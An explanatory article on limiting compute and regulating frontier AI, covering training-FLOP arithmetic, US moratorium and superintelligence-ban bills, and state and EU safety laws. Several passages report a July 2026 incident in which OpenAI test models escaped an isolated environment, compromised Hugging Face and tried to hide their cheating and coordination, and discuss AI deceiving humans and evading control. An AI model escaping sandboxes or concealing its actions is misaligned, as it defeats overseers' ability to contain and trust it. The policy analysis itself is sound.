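# Limits on computing power and regulation as political responses to the risks of frontier AI, and what voters can do about them

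## What is compute, and why would a government limit it?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several governments regulate it or are considering doing so. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organizations. The European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In 2026 members of the US Congress introduced bills that would go further by halting the construction of AI data centers or pausing work on the most powerful systems. The sponsors think that these systems could cause a catastrophe and that the companies building them will not stop on their own.

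### Chips, data centers and models

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network is in practice a long list of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to calculate an output. Training sets those numbers. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens and then adapt the model with shorter rounds of further training, known as fine-tuning. Inference means running the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question.

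Training and inference consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. The dominant chips in AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. A large training run links tens of thousands of GPUs inside a data center, an industrial building with heavy cooling and power equipment. Most AI developers rent the chips from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but users ask for so many answers that inference uses more compute overall. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about one part training to four parts inference.

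A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time, and frontier models have so far had the largest compute budgets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute used to train notable models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. GPU performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. They kept buying because a model's prediction error falls smoothly, following a power law, as its compute, data and size increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Scaling laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, which can happen suddenly.

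Advocates of limits worry about two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of human control. Misuse means that a person or state uses a capable model to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Loss of human control means that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it gave legislators a concrete example to cite.

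### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. For a standard language model, the total for a training run follows from the size of the model and the amount of text:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organization that tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The algorithm then works backward to find out how to reduce the error. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and on its inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as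 many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

This is just over 10^25, a number that recurs in the law and the bills. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) calculates a figure about 160 times smaller, 7.5 × 10^22, for a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters.

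Anyone who knows the hardware can reach the same total by another route, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually achieved. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the Commission's examples. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method note for its database, gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs. At 40%, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Ten thousand of them do 4 × 10^18, and so

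10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A run of 10^26 operations takes 100,000 chips the same 29 days, or 10,000 chips the better part of a year.

These conversions assume that every chip works on a single run from start to finish and that utilization is 40%. At 30% the 29 days become 39, and at 50% they become 23. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so a company with current hardware needs fewer chips. Chips also work faster when they store numbers less precisely. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to a less precise format reaches a legal threshold in fewer days.

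Electricity use is a third way to estimate a site's computing power. According to Epoch AI's note, a server with eight H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips draw about 13 megawatts and 100,000 draw about 128 megawatts, before cooling. An inspector who knows only the size of a building's grid connection can therefore make a fair guess at the largest training run it could host in a month.

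Which computation counts toward the total is partly a matter of convention. If a developer generates 100 synthetic text samples that are not publicly accessible and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Developers may choose their own method of estimation as long as they believe the result is within 30% of the true figure. The 200-billion-parameter model above exceeds the threshold by 20%, which is within that margin. A threshold is therefore less precise than it looks, although the margin of error is small compared with the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26.

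### Why compute and not data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues made the argument for governing AI through compute in the form people still use. The paper has nineteen authors, including OpenAI staff and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They start with the three technical inputs to an AI model (data, algorithms and compute) and add the talent of the people who combine them. They then ask which of these a government could observe and control, and single out four properties of compute.

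Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips in a facility that can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars, and require permits and a large allocation of power. Such a facility is hard to hide, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site.

Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict, because anyone who has downloaded a dataset or a paper can easily copy it. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

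Compute can be measured, because an official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. There is no comparable measure of a research team's skill, and substitutes such as citation counts favor some fields and older researchers.

Finally, compute comes from few suppliers. At the time of the paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. New entrants need many years and billions of dollars, so a rule that binds a handful of firms covers most of the world's supply.

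Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, as follows. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

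Governments regulate most products when they are sold or used, and could try the same with AI. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but doubt they would be enough against the worst risks. A copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, thieves can steal it, and a developer who publishes the parameters cannot recall them. A model could also do damage inside the company that built it before any customer used it. If this is right, it is best to intervene before or during training, when the project still depends on a large and visible computing cluster.

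Proponents of this argument acknowledge that it has gaps. Satellite images of a data center do not show what the chips inside are doing, and most large data centers mainly run ordinary software. A government needs reports from the developer or the cloud company to learn whether a training run has passed some limit, and this reporting creates risks to privacy and trade secrets. Small specialized models can also be dangerous while using little compute. Sastry and colleagues list ways a government could use compute to see what developers are doing, steer resources or enforce rules, but they disagree about which of these would be desirable, and they do not recommend a cap or a moratorium. People who cite the four properties to support a freeze are right that it would be feasible, but they need other arguments to show that it would be wise.

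Later work has mostly made narrower claims about what compute can be used for. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still call training compute the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before release, since developers can estimate it in advance and outsiders can check it. But they recommend using it only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny. They also report that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of synthetic data and of letting models "reason" for longer when in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, so a developer can change a model substantially without a training run large enough for anyone to notice.

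Inference is the largest addition. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty tied to inference. It concludes that thresholds work as a first screen but do not govern what happens to a model afterward. The shift toward inference may also give governments a new means of control, because heavy inference needs large data centers too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests that cloud providers could check the identity of customers who buy a lot of inference compute.

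### Four kinds of policy

Proposals to act on compute differ in what they restrict, and public debate often runs them together.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US Senate in March, would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium relies on officials being able to see a building site without knowing anything about software. It would slow the growth of both training and inference, but it would not limit what companies train in existing data centers. According to the sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill covers any facility that develops or operates AI models at scale, and also facilities above 20 megawatts with certain high-performance equipment. By the arithmetic above, 20 megawatts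 can power roughly 15,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in under three weeks.

Others would cap training runs, wherever they take place. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause training runs of 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies could still add chips to run models they had already released. The cap is harder to enforce than a freeze because it works only if the government can find out how developers use their chips.

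Export controls restrict who may own the chips. The US rules of October 2022, which the government tightened a year later, target data-center chips and the machines that make them, and largely exempt consumer products such as gaming chips. The controls rely on there being few suppliers. They do not limit what an American company may build at home, so they can slow a rival country without slowing the leading developers.

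The mildest approach uses compute only as a trigger for duties. A developer whose model passes a threshold must notify a regulator, test the model or report accidents, and may then carry on. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations and imposes such duties on its developer. In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing of systems above 10^26 operations before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Voters can therefore learn little about how strict a law is from its threshold alone. At 10^25 operations, the EU requires paperwork and safety tests, while the Sanders–Casar bill would require a halt.

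Any fixed threshold also covers more models as time passes. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first in its data to do so a year later. It projected that about 30 models would reach that level by the start of 2027, which would be more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues would single out. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the head of the new department adjust the threshold every year, while under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill a new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

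## What would the bills that limit compute do?

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate versions of both the data-center moratorium (S. 4214 in the Senate, H.R. 9442 in the House) and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The second bill would pause large training runs and permanently prohibit systems more capable than people. Neither is law. Their effects would depend largely on a few definitions, some of which are looser than the bills' titles suggest.

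### Which buildings the moratorium would cover

The bill filed in the U.S. Congress defines an AI data center as the buildings, equipment and fixed items, such as server racks, that one owner or several companies under common control have on a single site or on connected sites. This definition prevents a company from dividing a large campus into several small ones on paper. It could also cover more than the drafters intended, because cloud companies link distant data centers by fiber and the bill doesn't define whether a cable makes two sites "connected".

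The bill covers such a site if someone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any such site, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has equipment typical of AI, meaning either liquid cooling or racks that can each receive at least 20 kilowatts.

The bill does not define "at scale" or tell any agency to define it. A data center with 50,000 GPUs serving a chatbot plainly qualifies. It is unclear whether a university cluster with 500 GPUs does, so the university might have to wait for a court to decide.

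The power figures are more precise, and they fit AI hardware fairly well. A rack with two eight-chip H100 servers draws over 20 kilowatts. An owner could stay below that figure with one server per rack and air cooling, but would need a much larger hall. A company that trained big models there would probably still be using the site for AI at scale, so the power test matters mostly where officials do not know what the chips are doing. Its drawback is that it also covers some buildings that have nothing to do with AI, such as one that houses a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting.

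A site just below the 20-megawatt limit could still perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training at which Sanders's other bill would require a halt. Even if cooling and other overhead take a tenth of the power, the site could run about 14,000 H100s, which would reach that amount in about 21 days at 40% utilization. A 5-megawatt site would take about twelve weeks.

A limit set in megawatts also becomes looser over time. If the next generation of chips does twice as many operations per watt, a 20-megawatt site would finish the run in ten or eleven days. A threshold set in operations instead becomes stricter over time. The moratorium bill has no procedure for adjusting its 20-megawatt limit, so Congress would have to amend the law to lower it as chips improve.

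### What would stop, and for how long

As soon as it became law, the bill would bar companies from starting or continuing "the construction or upgrading" of AI data centers. They would have to stop work on half-finished sites, and the bill makes no exception for projects that already have permits or customers.

The strictness of this freeze depends on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill also leaves undefined. Owners regularly replace old chips with faster ones. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment and server racks, so replacing a rack with a better one seems to count as upgrading. On that reading, the bill would roughly fix the country's AI computing power at its level on the day of enactment. If courts decided that "upgrading" covers only building work, companies could multiply the computing power in their existing halls, within the limits of their power supply.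 The choice between these readings probably matters more than the 20-megawatt figure.

Only Congress could end the moratorium. It would have to pass one or more laws that require federal review and approval of AI products before release, give workers a share of the economic gains from AI, and include policies to prevent job losses. The laws would also have to prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving government subsidies. They would have to require the data centers to create union jobs and let affected communities reject them. One of the laws would have to expressly end the moratorium.

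Of these conditions, only the review of AI products deals directly with catastrophic risk. Some of the others are nearly impossible to meet if taken literally, since any building that runs partly on fossil fuel adds a little to climate change. In practice, though, the list is a bargaining position, because no official would have to certify that the conditions hold. Congress itself would decide whether they had been met, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them, since one Congress cannot bind the next.

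The main obstacle to repeal would be legislative procedure. A repeal would need a majority in the House, the president's signature (or two-thirds of both chambers) and normally 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, where a minority can use the filibuster to block most bills. Forty-one senators could therefore keep the moratorium in force even if most of Congress wanted to end it. Because the bill has no expiry date, it is hard to pass and would be about as hard to undo. The difficulty of repeal may appeal to people who expect industry lobbying to weaken any temporary rule, but it should worry anyone who thinks the case for a freeze could change quickly.

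### Inspections and exports

The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's water and electricity use, emissions, wastewater, noise, wages, job numbers and financing. To check this information and compliance with the freeze, the Secretary could issue subpoenas, send written questions, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

The required contents do not include the number and type of chips or the training runs they perform. The list is a minimum, so a Secretary could add them, but as drafted it is more useful to residents worried about their water supply than to officials worried about a dangerous model. The bill contains no fines or prison terms. A company that kept building would put its later permits at risk and would presumably face a lawsuit to stop the work.

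The export clause is far broader than the existing controls on sales to China. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban the export or resale of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or other large-scale training and deployment. The ban would cover use in any country that lacks laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. A foreign moratorium would not be enough, so a country that froze its own data centers but passed no law on sharing AI profits with workers would arguably still be subject to the ban.

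This prohibition would begin on the day of enactment, before the United States had any such laws itself. Probably no country would qualify, so American companies would in effect have to stop selling AI hardware abroad, even to allies. The clause has no end date, so it would outlast the moratorium.

### The pause on training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sets its threshold in computing operations rather than megawatts. According to The Standard, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations keeps developers from staying below the threshold by moving part of the arithmetic into whole-number formats. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy one that they had not yet released. Models already in public use could apparently remain available.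 According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who introduced the House version, told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems.

Epoch AI projects that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027. The pause has a lower threshold of 10^25, so it would also cover models between the two. If the projection holds, the pause would apply to well over 30 models, including more than each leading company's newest product.

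The bill's ban on fine-tuning is stricter than its compute threshold. Fine-tuning needs so little compute that a rule counting each training run separately would miss it, but this bill restricts changes to the model. A hospital that adapted a downloaded copy of a large open model to its own records would be modifying a covered system, even if it needed only a few chips for an afternoon, and officials would be unlikely to detect it.

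The same wording could also stop developers from fixing safety flaws in released models, for instance when users find a way around the refusal to give weapons instructions. The Standard's account mentions no exception for such fixes. Without one, known flaws would remain in the models that people use every day during the pause, although companies could still filter inputs and outputs or withdraw a model.

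The pause would not cover small models, including specialized biological ones. Companies could also keep adding data centers during a two-year pause, so they would end it with much more compute and could then train larger models than before in less time. The moratorium alone would let training continue in existing data centers. Supporters who want a lasting slowdown therefore have a reason to want both bills.

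According to The Standard, the training pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was "fully staffed" and had issued its safety rules. The executive branch would largely decide when that happened, though Congress would have to fund the department and the Senate would vote on the president's nominee for secretary. Officials would then write the rules, which companies could challenge in court. None of these steps has an obvious deadline, and the department could prolong the pause by saying it needed more staff.

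Under this bill, leaving the department empty would prolong the pause, so a president who opposes limits would do better to fill the posts quickly with sympathetic people and issue lenient rules. The secretary could also use the yearly adjustment to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^28, which would exempt nearly all current models from the law without the approval of Congress. The pause is therefore much easier to end than the data-center moratorium, and its strictness would depend on who held office.

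Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Crossing the threshold would therefore bring a company under a licensing system.

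### "Match", "exceed" or "surpass"

The permanent ban would apply to artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors have defined in more than one way. The September 3 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, used the phrase "surpass human intelligence". Sanders and Casar's accompanying one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Senate bill followed on September 23. The sponsors' release that day, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

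The accounts published when the bill was introduced or later agree with that last version. The Standard uses "surpasses" and "across most fields" for the House bill, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) uses "exceeds". So the introduced bill most likely requires a system to be better than people, and "match" seems to come from an earlier draft. However, courts apply the statutory text, not press releases or other paraphrases.

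The choice between "match" and "exceed" matters because artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that equals human reasoning, while superintelligence goes beyond it. A ban on systems that "match" people would prohibit AGI, the stated goal of several leading companies, whereas a ban on systems that "exceed" people would let those companies reach human level but require them to stop somewhere past it.

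The gap between AGI and superintelligence is narrower than it sounds, because AI abilities are uneven. By the time a model equals people at its worst tasks, it will be far ahead of them at its best ones. Suppose a regulator listed 100 cognitive fields and a model was better than people in 51 and hopeless in the rest. It would count as superintelligence because it exceeded humans "across most domains", though hardly anyone would call it AGI. With a different list, the same model might pass easily. The result also depends on whether the model has to beat an average adult or the best specialist in each field. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have been better than people at certain specialized tasks for decades, and that regulators would have to decide when a broad enough set of improvements becomes unacceptable.

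A system could also count as superintelligence if it were able "to plan and execute the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", as the Los Angeles Times describes it. The sponsors' release adds overthrowing the federal government as an example. This part of the definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, and it could cover a narrow system that was poor at most human work. But no one can test for this capability directly. Evaluators would have to infer it from smaller skills, such as breaking into computers or designing a pathogen, and competent evaluators could disagree about the same model.

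### Precursors and penalties

Developers cannot be certain before training whether a model will cross such a line, so the bill also prohibits systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". In Roll Call, Casar gives the examples of being able to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify their own functions. He also says in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

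This is a sensible early warning, and because it does not depend on compute, it might cover the small biological models that the pause would miss. Read literally, though, parts of it describe systems that already exist. OpenAI's models tried to hide their cheating and coordination during the Hugging Face incident in July, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), which shows some capacity to deceive humans. Any system that explains chemistry well gives some help to a person designing a chemical weapon. Its effect would depend on how much help or deception the department would tolerate.

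It is also unclear what would happen to a released model that failed. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with precursor characteristics, while the sponsors' release has the department "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities and reserves destruction for superintelligence itself. Removing capabilities would leave today's chatbots on the market in altered form, but a ban could take some of them down, which would be hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. The sponsors probably want existing models altered rather than banned, but the bill would give a strict secretary grounds to go further.

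Unlike the moratorium, this bill has severe penalties. People who recklessly break certain provisions could receive fines and up to 20 years in prison, a maximum that Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that this applies to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside any company, and The Standard mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry for others. Recklessness generally means that a person knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Prison might therefore be a risk for an executive who read an internal warning and kept training a model, but not for one who trained it in good faith and was surprised by the result.

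Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Courts might hesitate to go that far against a firm with thousands of employees and government customers. Company lawyers would probably worry day to day about the lesser sanctions that Tom's Guide describes, which are loss of authorization and forfeiture of assets and intellectual property that could include the model itself.

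### Where the bills stand

Both bills were still in committee as of early December 2026. Sanders introduced S. 4214 without cosponsors on March 25, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which also has S. 5493. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced H.R. 10538 on September 24. Its original sponsors include Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, and it went to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

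Bills that have not passed expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive the superintelligence ban when the new Congress convenes. Casar said in September that the ban should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, and Ansari has since called for a pause and a ban to head the party's agenda on "day 1". Both speak for the party's progressive wing. A majority also does not give Democrats 60 Senate votes or the signature of President Trump, who told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence."

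People who share the sponsors' fears disagree about the ban. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

Most other federal proposals on the same risks would not limit compute. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require testing but would not cap training. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, so the bill has support from both parties, but not much. The bill also has its own definition of superintelligence, which Congress Docket summarizes as including long-term autonomous operation and "superhuman cognitive performance", so a system that only matched people would not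 meet that description.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, is milder. It would have a federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, and Common Dreams notes that following them would be voluntary. Another House bill, the Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would also create a department for AI, but AIP lists no cosponsors for it.

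Possible 2028 presidential candidates have also begun to publish plans. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced what the Los Angeles Times describes as a plan to regulate AI. A voter who wants a limit on compute should check whether a candidate's plan contains one, since a promise to regulate AI can mean anything from voluntary guidelines to a halt at 10^25 operations.

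## What would regulation require without limiting compute?

Regulation without a limit on compute lets companies keep building more powerful systems as long as they meet certain conditions. These can include, from lightest to heaviest, publishing a safety plan, reporting accidents, hiring an auditor, submitting models for testing, obtaining a license and obeying an order to shut a system down. The European Union and three US states have laws of this kind. Congress has introduced bills but has not passed any so far, and the White House has relied on voluntary promises and, in one case, on export controls.

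### Safety plans

California enacted the first American law on frontier AI safety in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before counts as large and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan explains how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them and how it protects the model's parameters from theft. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), and BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million.

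The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't include job losses, however large, and it covers deaths, injuries and damage only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

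The weakness of such plans is that each company writes its own, so a company with a lax plan can comply fully. Each company chooses what level of capability triggers safeguards and what those safeguards are. SB 53 does let the state enforce promises that companies could otherwise quietly drop. Complying takes little extra work for a company that already has a plan, which may be why some of the industry accepted the bill. A California Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters and two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

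New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and now largely follows California's law. It has the same trigger of 10^26 operations and exempts companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). After passing the act, legislators amended it to cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. The act does go beyond a fixed list of duties by giving a new state office the power to write rules, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

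### Incident reports

In Illinois, any developer above 10^26 operations must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. A large developer that fails to report faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a developer with less than $500 million in revenue has the same duty but seems to face no fine.

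The Illinois law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its parameters stolen counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face, apparently injured nobody. Under this law, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models' attempts to hide their actions had deceived the company in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Company lawyers could dispute whether an incident meets that standard until well after the 72-hour deadline.

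The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House, also has a trigger of 10^26 operations and a 72-hour deadline, but it doesn't require an injury. Any loss of control or theft of parameters would count, and the fine could reach $1 million per violation per day. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five AI companies to report incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review, but the companies can decline.

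### Audits

If a law requires only a safety plan, the public has to take a company's word that it is following the plan. Illinois was the first state to require an independent check (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid it to copy them or take them off the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The fines for violations are the same as for a missed incident report.

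These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace it the next year. The auditor checks only whether the company has followed the law and its own plan, not whether the plan is good. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that counts as large, so it may matter less than the embarrassment of a bad report.

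Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have tried to write a stronger federal version. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes their first attempt, a 269-page draft from June. It would have required every frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue to bring in a licensed auditor every six months, but only for three years. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed the draft. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-safety part separately as the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, as Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced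 AI* (2026) shows. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act has two levels of audit. A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models it uses only internally. The fine for violations is again up to $1 million a day.

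Under the bill, "adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company and the damage fell on everyone else. The bill also makes licensed assessors immune from lawsuits except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so victims could not sue an assessor for carelessness alone. But an assessor who approved unsafe models could lose its license.

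### Tests, licenses and liability

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, S. 2938, would have the government do the testing. As filed, it would require anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system above 10^26 operations to take part in an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and parameters. Nobody could release such a system, even as a free download, without doing so. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, whereas most of the other laws and bills set a maximum fine.

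A developer could nevertheless release a model that failed the tests, because the bill makes release conditional only on taking part in the program and gives the Secretary of Energy no power to block a release. The tests would mainly produce information. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that covers licensing requirements and monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than the Congress Docket summary suggests. A system that only matches people across most fields can qualify if it can also act on its own for long periods and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control.

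The EU AI Act makes developers responsible for testing their models. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum in California.

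Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published a framework that falls between these approaches. The National Law Review describes its main elements as enforceable safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. The framework will have no trigger or penalty until someone turns it into a bill. That bill will amount to more than paperwork only if a failed audit blocks the release.

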